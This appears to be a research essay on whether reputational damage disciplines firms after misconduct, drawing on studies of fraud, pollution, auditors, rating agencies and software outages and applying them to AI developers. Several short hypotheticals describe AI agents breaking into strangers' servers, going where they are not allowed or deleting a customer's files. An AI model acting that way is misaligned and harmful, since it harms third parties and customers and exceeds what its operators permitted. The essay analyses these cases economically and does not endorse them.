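False accounts damage a firm's reputation more than almost any other misconduct. They directly harm investors and lenders, who set the share price and the cost of credit and rely on the accounts for almost every other judgement about the firm. A weak safeguard in an AI model normally casts no doubt on the developer's accounts, so the $253 million in the table is a poor estimate of the loss after a safety failure.

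The subtraction would also be harder. The invented developer earns 1,000 a year and is worth 20,000 if investors expect its profit to grow by 5% a year. After a serious failure, investors conclude that regulators will slow its releases, and they lower their growth forecast to 4%. At the same 10% discount rate, the developer is now worth about 16,700, a fall of 17%, although no customer has left or is expected to. Unless the researcher can estimate the effect of the slower releases, the whole 17% will look like a reputational loss.

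The method doesn't work for unlisted developers. The 2008 study had to drop 161 of its 585 firms because they had no usable share price on any of the relevant days. A private company gets a new valuation only when it sells shares, and months of other news can come between sales. The kind of evidence Alexander used, such as reports of customers who left, is better for these developers.

A newly listed company like Anthropic has a daily share price, but ordinary swings can hide a small reaction to a safety report. If shares typically move 4% on a day without news, averaging over 400 firms would reduce that noise to about 0.2%, provided their movements were unrelated. Studies of older industries can detect small effects this way. Few AI developers are listed, and their shares tend to move together, so averaging would reduce the noise less.

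The researcher also has to decide what to compare the company's share price with. If all AI companies' shares fall on the same day for an unrelated reason, a researcher who compares the company with the whole stock market will wrongly attribute its fall to the safety failure. Comparing it with other AI companies avoids this, but if the failure has made customers distrust AI in general, the rivals' shares will fall too, and subtracting their fall will hide the damage.

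At a large group such as Google's parent company, even a heavy loss in the AI business could have little effect on the group's total value. If AI models made up 10% of a group's value and lost a quarter of their worth, the group's shares would fall by only 2.5%.

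## Do firms lose business when they harm strangers and not customers?

When a firm harms strangers, the total value of its shares usually falls by no more than the amount it must legally pay, so little or none of the fall can be attributed to lost business. Most of this evidence concerns pollution and financial offences. But some business buyers do drop suppliers that have harmed strangers, and import records show fairly well which ones.

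### Pollution

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) explains why reputation might do little to prevent pollution. In its example, an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and ruins the fishing downstream. The fishermen were never its customers, and its customers still get the same plated parts.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested the idea on a larger sample, 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. The figures here come from a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when the first report was of formal charges. Where the penalties were known, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or legal compliance cost an average of $93.6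 million.

These legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a firm's market value, more than the average loss in share value of 0.62%, which leaves no loss to attribute to reputation. Excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounts for about 20.5% of the loss, but that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at face value, a fifth of a 1.69% fall is about $3.5 million for a firm worth $1 billion, compared with $253 million for false accounts.

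Firms that faced larger fines or damages lost more share value, but the type of harm made no clear difference. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law is the main discipline on polluters. Their cases all came from one newspaper, which probably left out minor violations. This selection should have made reputational losses look larger, since customers are more likely to hear about a newsworthy case.

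The sample ends before social media and before many investors paid attention to companies' environmental records. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and repeated the analysis on newer data. Share prices fell less than in the original sample, and the reputational loss was still not statistically significant. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the firms' market values, so the law deterred a firm of a given value less than it once had, and reputational losses had not offset the decline.

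In the thesis that preceded the replication, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Brady (2018) suggests that new violations surprised investors less once investors were watching firms' environmental records. If so, share prices at firms with poor records may have been lower even before a new violation, and an event study would miss that part of the loss.

Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, studied 73 events at electric power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992. They chose events that caused ill will but didn't affect product quality or break commitments to workers or suppliers. Overall, share prices showed no significant reaction. Jones and Rubin took this as evidence that the large losses found in other studies were real, because a faulty method should have produced large losses here too.

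However, most American households in those years could buy electricity from only one local company, so the study can't separate customers who didn't mind the harm from customers who had no alternative.

### British financial penalties

Polluters and firms that falsify their accounts harm different victims, but they also work in different industries and answer to different regulators. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a cleaner comparison by studying offences that the same British authorities punished between 2001 and 2011.

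In those years the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Investors rarely sued afterwards. Armour and colleagues could therefore subtract the actual penalty on the day investors learned of it, without guessing what investors expected the firm to pay.

The study started with 83 announcements about listed companies or their subsidiaries and excluded 43, mostly because news of the case had come out before the announcement. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering.

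| | Harmed customers or investors | Harmed third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine, as a share of market value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation, as a share of market value | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was about nine times the average fine. This loss came entirely from the firms that had hurt customers or investors. Firms that had harmed third parties showed a small gain, which was not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the authorities had not found an offence against customers.

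Fines don't explain the difference, because the firms that hurt third parties paid larger fines relative to their value. The difference also doesn't seem to come from investors counting the profits a firm would lose by stopping the offence. Among firms that had hurt customers or investors, the loss was no larger when the offence had clearly been profitable. Adjusting for the size of the firm, its penalty, its industry and the 2007 financial crisis narrowed the gap between the two groups from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points, and the remaining gap was still statistically significant.

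Fourteen cases is not many, though. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true fall of nearly 2%. Half of the cases were failures to report transactions properly, for which HSBC and UBS, for example, each paid £100,000 in 2005. Customers might react more strongly to something that shocked them.

Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, studied more serious accusations of human rights violations. Almost none of the companies in their data faced legal sanctions, so they could treat any fall in the share price as reputational. They also tested whether investors reacted more when media coverage was heavier or clearly blamed the company, or when campaign groups and social media took up the case. They found no stock market effects.

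### Buyers that did cut their purchases

In *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains*, Bisetti, She and Žaldokas (2023) measured customers' reactions directly by counting shipping containers. US importers must declare what they receive by sea and who sent it, so the records include small private suppliers. Bisetti and colleagues matched these records with reports of pollution, forced labour, accidents and similar incidents at foreign suppliers. They compared trade in the three years before and after each incident with trade in supplier relationships that had no such incident.

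After an incident, US buyers imported 29.9% fewer containers from the supplier, or 31.8% fewer in the published version of the study by Bisetti and colleagues. The chance that a buyer would end the relationship rose by 4.3 percentage points, to about one and a half times the usual rate. Buyers that stayed took 18.3% fewer containers. The cuts lasted more than three years on average.

These results seem to contradict the pollution studies, but they depend heavily on who the buyers were. Bisetti and colleagues compared buyers of the same supplier and found larger cuts among those whose shareholders cared about environmental and social issues. Companies listed on a stock exchange cut their purchases by about 20 percentage points more than private ones. An accident that stopped production, or doubts about the supplier's quality, should have affected both groups, so neither explains why listed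 companies cut more.

Consumer boycotts don't seem to explain the cuts either. US retailers sold fewer of the affected importers' products, but prices rose, and a boycott should have lowered them.

The buyers were still protecting themselves, but from their own shareholders rather than from a bad product. On average, a buyer's shares fell by 0.1% around the time of a supplier's incident. Kellogg Insight (2024) describes a separate study that also linked bad news about suppliers to the buyer's later stock returns. A buyer has more reason to react when a supplier harms strangers if its own investors will hold the supplier's behaviour against it.

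The cuts may also have changed how suppliers behaved. Suppliers that lost more trade improved more afterwards, while those that lost none didn't improve. Buyers tended to come back only when a supplier had both lost trade and improved. This is a correlation, and some suppliers may have improved for other reasons, but it is what one would expect if the threat of losing customers made suppliers improve.

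Buyers that cut their purchases saw their gross profit margins fall by 0.9%. They cut more when the supplier was small and its goods were easy to replace. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bermejo, Ghofrani and Villegas-Sanchez, 2025) similarly found that firms dropped suppliers of generic inputs after bad environmental or social news, but often kept suppliers of specialised ones. Ending a relationship for this reason raised the buyer's operating costs by 4.4% and lowered its productivity by 3.6%.

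The law can also give buyers a reason to act. In June 2020 a newspaper revealed that Germany planned to make companies with at least 500 employees check their suppliers for human rights and environmental abuses, with fines of up to 2% of turnover. *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025) compared firms just above and just below that size. In the six months after the news, the larger firms cut their imports of products from high-risk sources by up to 23%, mostly by ending the trade entirely. The law had not yet taken effect, and the suppliers had not necessarily committed any new abuses.

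The effect was uneven, and Koetter and colleagues found no significant change in total imports for the average firm. They couldn't identify individual suppliers, so they measured risk by country and industry. If the firms judged risk the same way, a careful factory in a high-risk industry could have lost customers as easily as a careless one. A duty to check suppliers rewards good behaviour only if buyers can tell which suppliers behave well.

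Some broader studies also find that misconduct is costly, but they group different kinds of victims together. The Strategic Management Society's *Yes, Corporate Social Misbehavior Harms Your Brand Globally* describes a study of 335 subsidiaries whose sales suffered after reports of misconduct by their parent companies. The misconduct included pollution, corruption and discrimination, and the victims of discrimination are often a firm's own employees.

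*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) found that investors reacted negatively across 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents. Governance incidents can include fraud against investors, and share prices may fall partly because investors expect fines. Neither study shows that customers leave when a firm harms only strangers.

Employees are trading partners too, and they may care more than customers do about harm to strangers. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) reports Cornell University research that found workers were more likely to quit after corporate misconduct, ranging from environmental damage to fraud.

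### Criminal misuse, outside systems and catastrophes

The closest parallel to criminals misusing an AI model is probably money laundering. A bank with weak checks lets criminals move money, much as a developer with weak safeguards lets them use its model to write scams or break into computers. Either way, the victims may have no dealings with the firm. The British study included four money-laundering cases in its third-party group, which showed no reputational loss. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers, because criminal misuse doesn't make a model any worse for honest customers.

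Stronger safeguards can also inconvenience honest customers. A security company that tests its clients' defences may find that a cautious model refuses legitimate work. If the company switches to a more permissive developer, the first developer loses revenue because of its safeguards.

The import studies suggest which AI customers might react anyway. A listed company that advertises the name of the model in its product has more to fear from a scandal than a private firm that uses the same model to sort invoices. But for the listed company to react, its investors would have to care about AI misuse as some investors already care about forced labour, and another model would have to do the job about as well. The legal duty would also have to cover the kind of harm involved. The German law emphasises child labour and other human rights abuses, so it gives a buyer no obvious reason to check how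 well an AI developer keeps out hackers.

When an AI model damages an outside company's systems, as models did in the breaches of July 2026, the victim is easier to identify than most scam victims. The company can investigate, complain publicly and perhaps sue. But the developer loses business only if its customers fear similar trouble in their own systems.

Customers could be among the victims of a catastrophe, but leaving the developer would do little to protect them. Suppose a bank worries that its developer's model could help someone start a pandemic. If the bank moves to a more careful developer, the dangerous model is still available to everyone else, so the bank and its staff face almost the same risk as before. The bank would pay the full cost of moving and get a tiny share of the benefit. If the bank instead worries that an unreliable model might delete its records, it can escape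 that risk by leaving.

Governments could make up for weak reputational discipline with larger legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues explain in their 1999 paper that, under the standard economic theory of penalties, a firm's expected legal and reputational penalties should together equal the harm it does. If customers impose no penalty, the expected legal penalty alone should equal the harm. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a column about the British study, concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to trading partners.

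### What harm to strangers can tell a customer

Customers may still have a selfish reason to care when a firm harms strangers, because the failure can reveal poor controls that might hurt them next. Karpoff and colleagues (1999) credit a version of this argument to the economist Mark Cohen, who suggested that dumping waste or falsifying documents might make customers doubt the safety or quality of a firm's products. In 1980, for example, US prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving regulators false figures about its releases into a river in West Virginia. A customer who relied on FMC's own test results might have wondered whether the company had falsified those too.

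Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI developer has poor control of its agents. One of the agents then attacks a stranger, which is five times as likely if control is poor as if it is good. The customer should raise its estimate of the chance of poor control to about 36%. If poor control would cost the customer 1,000 a year in expected damage, the customer's expected annual loss rises from 100 to about 360.

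If the expected loss from a rival's agents is still 100, moving to the rival saves the customer about 260 a year, which is worthwhile if moving costs the equivalent of 200 a year. But the attack may also make the customer more suspicious of the rival, whose agents work in much the same way. If the expected loss from the rival's agents rises to 250, moving saves only about 110, and the customer should stay.

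The older studies give this argument little support. Weak checks on money laundering could suggest that a bank is careless in other ways, but the third-party group that included those cases lost no value on average. In the import study, listed and private buyers reacted differently to the same incidents, so fears about quality can't fully explain the cuts, though they could explain the part common to both groups.

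AI agents may be different, because the same technology often serves customers and endangers strangers. An electroplating company's waste pipe has little to do with the quality of its plating, but an AI model that breaks into a stranger's server may be the same model that a customer has given passwords and access to its files. Studies of polluters therefore probably underestimate how customers would react to such a failure.

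Even a worried customer could keep using the agent but restrict it, by taking away its passwords, keeping it off important servers or making an employee approve each action. The developer might then lose some usage fees but keep the customer. If the failure happened during the developer's own testing, the customer may also decide that its systems are better protected than the test environment was.

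When an AI system harms a stranger, how much customers learn about their own risk depends on what failed. If an agent goes where it isn't allowed, every customer that uses similar agents has reason to worry, and the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. But a customer that uses a model to write software learns very little about its own risk when the model gives a stranger advice on making a weapon, so the developer has little commercial reason to strengthen the safeguard against such advice.

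## Do business customers leave a supplier that has failed them?

Some leave, but others stay. Suppliers that committed accounting fraud lost many times as much from reduced trade with their largest customers as they paid in fines. Audit firms have lost a quarter or more of their clients after scandals, though mostly once a regulator or prosecutor had stepped in. But credit rating agencies kept nearly all their business after the 2008 financial crisis. Sales at the software and data companies CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Equifax held steady or kept growing after some of the worst failures in their industries.

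### Large customers after a fraud

*Corporate fraud and the value of reputations in the product market* (Johnson, Xie and Yi, 2014) examines what customers did after a fraud, rather than what investors expected. US listed companies generally disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their sales, so researchers can follow that trade from year to year.

Johnson and colleagues compared 168 firms that investors had sued for fraud with 168 similar firms in the same industries. They measured whether each firm and its large customer stopped trading, how far the firm's dependence on that customer fell, and how far the firm's share of the customer's costs fell. According to the summary in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, trading relationships were more likely to break up after the fraud came out.

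*Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), CFA Institute's summary of the study for investment professionals, reports that the average firm lost $104 million in value through lower sales and $138 million through higher selling and administrative costs. Government fines averaged only $1.89 million and settlements with investors $11.72 million. The two larger figures count losses over many years, so they depend on how long the damage lasts. They also suggest that a supplier may have to spend more to keep the customers who stay.

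Johnson and colleagues found that losses estimated from share prices reflected real falls in revenue, which makes the large reputational losses estimated after false accounting more believable. Customers' shares also fell when investors sued the supplier, so a large customer may lose something whether it stays with the supplier or leaves.

In China, companies penalized for financial fraud lost business mainly from their largest customers. *The economic consequences of financial fraud* (Xin, Zhou and Hu, 2018) studied 294 penalties between 2004 and 2012. In the three years after the penalty, sales fell by 11.9% to 17.1% compared with similar firms. Sales to the five largest customers fell by 43.9% to 55.1%, while sales to small customers did not fall significantly. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so if they halved their spending, it would lose about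 an eighth of its revenue.

Some of the fall in China may not have resulted from customers' decisions. Companies that falsify their accounts often invent sales, and any invented sales to a large customer disappear when the fraud stops. Real customers may also have feared, as Enron's trading partners did, that the supplier would go bankrupt.

*Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary offences, using data on 51,295 violations by US listed companies from 2000 to 2022. Three-quarters concerned workplace safety, railroad safety or the environment, so most of the victims were probably workers or third parties.

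About 11% of the companies had a recorded violation in any given year. Companies with a major customer (one that provided at least 10% of their sales) were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have one, after adjusting for size and other differences. Their penalties were 23.4% lower. Companies that were about to report their first major customer already had fewer violations than similar companies, and they improved further afterwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that suppliers behave better to win such customers and that the customers then watch them. The lower number of violations beforehand could also mean that large customers choose suppliers that were already careful.

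After violations with heavy penalties, profitability and sales growth fell further at suppliers with major customers than at other suppliers. Suppliers also tended to have fewer major customers the following year. Some of the missing customers probably stayed but bought less, because a customer that cuts its purchases to 9% of the supplier's sales also drops out of the data. Light penalties had no clear effect. The link between major customers and good behaviour was stronger when rivals sold similar products, which makes a supplier easier to replace.

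By this definition, Anthropic had two major customers in 2025 but none in the first nine months of 2026. As a developer grows, each customer's threat to leave puts less pressure on it, even if the customer spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Customers that stay on different terms

A customer that distrusts a supplier can keep buying but ask for a safer contract. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote custom software. Such projects are hard to specify fully in advance, so the two sides have to settle who pays if the work takes longer than planned. The software firm pays under a fixed-price contract, unless the client later agrees to share the cost, while the client pays under a time-and-materials contract.

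Banerjee and Duflo found that both a firm's original contracts and the outcome of later renegotiation varied with signs of its reputation, such as its age. Younger firms more often worked for a fixed price and paid for more of the overruns themselves. Olken points out in *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1* that the theory behind such findings also implies a new seller may have to accept a loss at first to establish a relationship.

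An AI developer with a damaged reputation might likewise have to accept worse contract terms, such as offering discounts, taking on liability it used to refuse or letting customers inspect its test results. A count of departed customers would miss these concessions. However, Banerjee and Duflo compared firms with stronger and weaker reputations rather than following one firm before and after a failure, so their study can't show how much worse a contract gets for the supplier after a scandal.

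Large customers can also use reputation to discipline suppliers before anything goes wrong. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* describes an Italian utility that had awarded contracts on price alone. The utility announced that it would audit and score its suppliers and use the scores when awarding future contracts. Suppliers went from meeting an average of 25% of the audited parameters to meeting 90%, and the improvement lasted at least ten years.

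Prices did not change significantly overall. They fell right after the announcement, when suppliers were competing for contracts that would earn them a score, and rose once suppliers had good reputations to protect. This is close to what Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. But the utility could check the work itself, while few companies that buy AI could score a developer on how well it prevents rare disasters.

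### Auditors

If reputational discipline works on any business supplier, it should work on auditors. Companies hire auditors to check their accounts, and investors rely on the auditor's signature. If an auditor fails one client's investors and others stop trusting it, all its clients lose some of the credibility they are paying for, even those whose accounts it checked properly.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world until its client Enron collapsed in December 2001. *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) found that about 95% of the Andersen clients in its sample stayed until after prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. Clients with more press coverage, more analysts and more large institutional shareholders left sooner, as did those that had recently raised more money from investors. These companies probably had the most to lose from a distrusted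 auditor.

Departures after the indictment are weak evidence of what clients thought of Andersen's work, because by then clients had to consider whether the firm would survive. But many had already dismissed Andersen soon after Enron's bankruptcy, some before hiring a replacement, according to *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise*. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (2007) reports that clients with higher switching costs were more likely to follow their Andersen audit team to its new employer.

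Japan offers a cleaner test, because investors there rarely sued auditors and clients had time to leave before anyone expected the firm to close. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) examines the audit firm ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate. In April 2005 its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion). Over the following months prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices and indicted three of its auditors. Yet the firm had 469 listed clients in the fiscal year ending in March 2006, compared with 471 the year before.

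In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator ordered the audit firm ChuoAoyama to suspend its audits for two months, when most people had expected a modest fine. PwC split the firm in two at about the same time. In the next fiscal year ChuoAoyama and its successors had 362 clients. Skinner and Srinivasan report that 23.7% of clients left, compared with around 1% in most years at the other big firms.

Skinner and Srinivasan argue that these clients left because they doubted the quality of the audits. Larger clients and those with better growth prospects, which have more need of a trusted auditor, were more likely to leave. They also found that, for the clients that left soon after the suspension, none of the partners who had signed the accounts before the move signed them afterwards, so the clients weren't simply following their auditors. In 2007, after another scandal led PwC to close the firm,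 many clients did follow their auditors.

But the fraud and the indictments had been public for months before clients left. They learned from the suspension that the regulator distrusted the whole firm. Leaving also became easier, because Japanese companies must have an auditor at all times and many now had to find a temporary one anyway. Even so, three-quarters of the clients stayed with the firm.

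Evidence from other countries is mixed. Skinner and Srinivasan cite one study in which British companies generally kept their auditors after failed audits, and another in which unusually many German companies dropped KPMG after a fraud at one of its clients.

The largest recent departure of clients was from PwC in China, which had approved the accounts of the property developer Evergrande for 14 years. By July 2024 PwC's mainland firm had lost more than 20 of its 107 mainland-listed clients, according to The Irish Times' *PwC loses two-thirds of accounting revenues from clients listed in mainland China* (2024). Because the largest clients left first, the firm lost at least 561 million of the 869 million yuan in fees that all 107 had paid in 2023. The authorities had not yet punished PwC, but they were widely expected to.

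In September 2024, Chinese regulators imposed a record fine and a six-month suspension on PwC's mainland Chinese firm. Caixin's *PwC’s Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026) reports that the firm had fewer than 30 mainland-listed clients by April 2026. But mainland-listed clients had provided only a small part of the firm's income, and its total accounting revenue fell by about 15% between 2022 and 2024.

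It is hard to tell how much of this was due to reputation. The Star's *EY, KPMG benefit most from PwC China’s regulatory problems* (2024) reports that regulators had told state-owned and listed companies to be "extremely cautious" about hiring auditors with recent penalties. Caixin finds that PwC's biggest remaining clients on the mainland are mostly private or foreign-backed, which suggests that official pressure mattered. In Hong Kong, more than 20 major clients left PwC in May and June 2025, but Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were still clients in April 2026.

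### Why the rating agencies kept their business

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008 the leading agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage bonds, and an official US inquiry blamed them for helping to cause the financial crisis. The larger agencies' share of all ratings fell only from 98.8% at the end of 2007 to 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2013). The top three, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, took 94.7% of industry revenue in 2012, slightly more than the year before. They still had about 92% of the British market in 2024, according to the *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator.

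One reason is that bond issuers had almost no alternatives. When US securities regulators began using ratings in their rules in 1975, they accepted only those three agencies. Ten agencies had official status by 2013, but many investors still require ratings from the original three. CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only those three in several of its investment programmes, according to the newsletter Open Banker. An issuer that hired a more careful newcomer would lose potential buyers for its bonds.

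The other reason is that the customers, the bond issuers, had not been hurt. The issuer chooses and pays the agency, and a generous grade makes its bonds easier to sell. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) describes how investment banks could pick the agencies that offered the most favourable ratings and hire only those. (CMBS are bonds backed by commercial property loans.) The investors who lost money had relied on the ratings but had not paid for them.

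Credit rating agencies' income seems to have affected their ratings. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Bonds built from mortgages and other loans were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and they defaulted unusually often at every grade. Public-sector bonds, which brought in the least revenue, defaulted much less often.

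Losing customers can even make a supplier less careful. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied S&P after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for rating commercial property bonds. They compared its ratings with those of other agencies, which had usually rated the same bonds. They found that S&P eased its standards relative to its rivals and won back some of the lost deals over the same period. Issuers wanted lenient ratings, so S&P had a commercial reason to give them.

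### CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Equifax

CrowdStrike sells software that protects companies' computers from intruders. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to repair many of theirs by hand. SolarWinds sells software for monitoring computer networks. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. The hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. Equifax collects people's credit records and sells them to lenders and other businesses. In 2017 hackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with Equifax.

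The companies' own accounts give a fair idea of what happened next:

| Supplier | Who was hurt | Did customers leave? | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Business customers and the people they served | Gross retention slipped from about 98% to 97% | $3.06 billion in the year to January 2024, $3.95 billion the next year and about $4.8 billion the year after |
| SolarWinds | Business and government customers | Renewals of maintenance contracts slipped to just under 90% | About $720 million a year in 2020, 2021 and 2022, leaving out a division it spun off |
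| Equifax | Consumers | No published count; the US tax agency suspended a $7.2 million contract | $3.36 billion in 2017, $3.41 billion in 2018 and $3.51 billion in 2019 |

Gross retention is the share of last year's subscription revenue that a company keeps, excluding anything extra that customers buy. Net revenue retention includes those extra purchases, and CrowdStrike's fell after the outage. In January 2024, customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were spending $119. A year later, the figure was $112. Almost no customers left, but they increased their spending more slowly. Some of that slowdown would probably have happened anyway, because growth had been slowing before the outage.

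CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half and offered customers extra products and more flexible terms as compensation. The offer was generous, but it also served CrowdStrike's interests, because customers who start using more of a supplier's products are harder for competitors to win away.

SolarWinds' revenue didn't fall after the hack, but it stopped growing, which may be a real loss. The company was also moving its customers from one-off licences to subscriptions, which tends to reduce revenue at first, so the hack was not the only cause.

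Equifax's revenue growth slowed from about 7% in 2017 to 1% in 2018. Its customers had little reason to leave, because the records hackers stole were still accurate and lenders could go on using them. US mortgage lenders also normally needed reports from all three big credit bureaus, so they couldn't rely on the other two alone. The people whose records were stolen got some compensation through a 2019 legal settlement that cost Equifax at least $575 million.

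### What separated the cases

The evidence best fits the view that business customers leave a supplier that has failed them when they can easily replace it. Chen and colleagues found that reputational discipline was stronger where rivals sold similar products. ChuoAoyama's clients left once they had to look for another auditor anyway, while bond issuers and mortgage lenders had little choice about whom to use. SolarWinds fits this view less well, because other companies sold similar monitoring software, yet most customers renewed.

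It also mattered whether the failure made the product less useful. An auditor's signature is much less useful to a client when nobody trusts the auditor. CrowdStrike's customers suffered far more direct damage than ChuoAoyama's, but once they had repaired their machines, the software still detected intruders. They could reasonably treat the crash as one terrible mistake that the company was unlikely to repeat.

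Long contracts only partly explain why customers stay. Companies reappoint their auditors every year, and many SolarWinds customers renewed their maintenance annually, yet most stayed with their supplier. Long contracts mainly delay departures, so retention figures from the first few months after a failure may overstate how many customers will stay. CrowdStrike's figures are more convincing because more than a year after its failure, retention was still about 97%.

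These cases can't show how much a supplier's response helps it keep customers. CrowdStrike apologised, compensated its customers and kept them. PwC sent senior auditors to Japan and split its affiliate there in two, but still lost almost a quarter of the affiliate's clients. Suppliers probably try hardest when they expect to lose the most, so a simple comparison could make a good response look useless.

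Official action seems to have mattered more. Andersen's clients mostly waited for the indictment before leaving, and ChuoAoyama's for the suspension. PwC's mainland clients left when they expected a penalty. A regulator can investigate what customers can't, and its decision gives a worried finance director evidence to show the board. The decision can also force customers to leave, whatever they think of the supplier.

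These few famous cases are not a random sample. A failure usually becomes famous because the supplier is large, and large suppliers are often hard to replace. A small software company could lose a third of its customers after a bad update without making the news. Andersen, by contrast, is famous partly because it collapsed. The studies of fraud and violations cover many more companies, but only listed ones and misconduct that came to light.

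### Which of these does an AI developer resemble?

Whether customers leave depends on the failure. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the closest case is CrowdStrike. The customer is furious, but it may still need the product and may believe that the developer has fixed the fault. It can also keep using the model for other work. Kahn found that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage with little or no notice, so contracts protect Anthropic less than they protected CrowdStrike, although technical switching costs may still deter customers from switching. The first sign of trouble would then be lower spending by existing customers, which a count of departures would miss.

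If an AI system harms strangers, the developer is closer to Equifax, unless customers think the same system could harm them too.

AI developers also resemble auditors in some ways. A bank that uses a model to help decide on loans may have to persuade its regulator that the model is reliable, which is easier if the developer has a good reputation. If a regulator publicly declared the developer's controls inadequate, the bank would have a reason to leave even if the model had never made a mistake for it. The developer's reputation matters much less to customers that use a model to sort invoices or draft advertisements.

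The rating agencies are the most worrying comparison, because S&P eased its standards to win back customers. If enough customers left an AI developer for a more permissive model, the developer could win them back by weakening its own safeguards.

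## Are firms that sell to consumers punished harder?

Firms that sell to consumers often face a faster reaction after a failure, but there is little evidence that the reaction costs them more or lasts longer.

Consumers might punish a firm harder than business customers do because they can leave more easily. They can cancel a subscription or delete an app in a minute, without breaking a contract or rewriting software. They also follow the same news and can all react on the same day. A business may need months to get its lawyers, security team and finance director to approve a change of supplier.

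But each business customer matters far more. On average, one of Anthropic's large customers spends as much as about 9,500 of its small ones. A buyer of that size can afford to investigate its supplier, while hardly anyone will study a safety report before paying $20 for a month of chatbot use. Contracts and technical integration can keep a business with a supplier it no longer trusts, though, so better information doesn't necessarily lead to more departures.

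### Car recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, gave the best-known estimate of how much shareholders lose when a firm recalls a dangerous consumer product. They found that the loss was far larger than the recall's direct cost, and Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, puts their estimate at twelve times that cost. By that estimate, a carmaker that spent $10 million on letters, parts and labour would lose $120 million in market value.

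Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, re-examined the car recalls and found much weaker evidence of any loss than Jarrell and Peltzman had. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 of the 147 major recalls they identified at the four big US carmakers, excluding those the *Wall Street Journal* had hinted at in advance. The abnormal return was −0.64% over the day before the announcement and the day itself. Six and seven days after the announcement, the shares gained 1.11%, which more than made up for the fall. Jarrell and Peltzman had not included the sixth day in any of their calculations.

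Bromiley and Marcus suggest that investors may have overreacted to bad news and then corrected themselves, but they allow that the rebound could be an anomaly. Their other results don't depend on the rebound. Only one of the four periods they studied showed a significant fall: 1977–78, when the US government was enforcing recalls vigorously. The clearest losses were at Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy. The share price rose in about 40% of individual cases, so a manager who had lived through three or four recalls could easily have concluded that investors didn't care.

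Studies with larger samples do find losses. UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars* reports that recalls by six American and Japanese carmakers led, on average, to notable losses for shareholders. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* found significant price falls across 1,460 US recalls of various products between 1990 and 2014, with the size depending on the industry. But the economic consultancy NERA estimated that the toymaker Mattel's recalls of several Chinese-made toys in 2007 had a negligible effect on its market value, despite heavy press coverage. Parents had an obvious reason to protect their children, yet investors didn't expect them to abandon the company.

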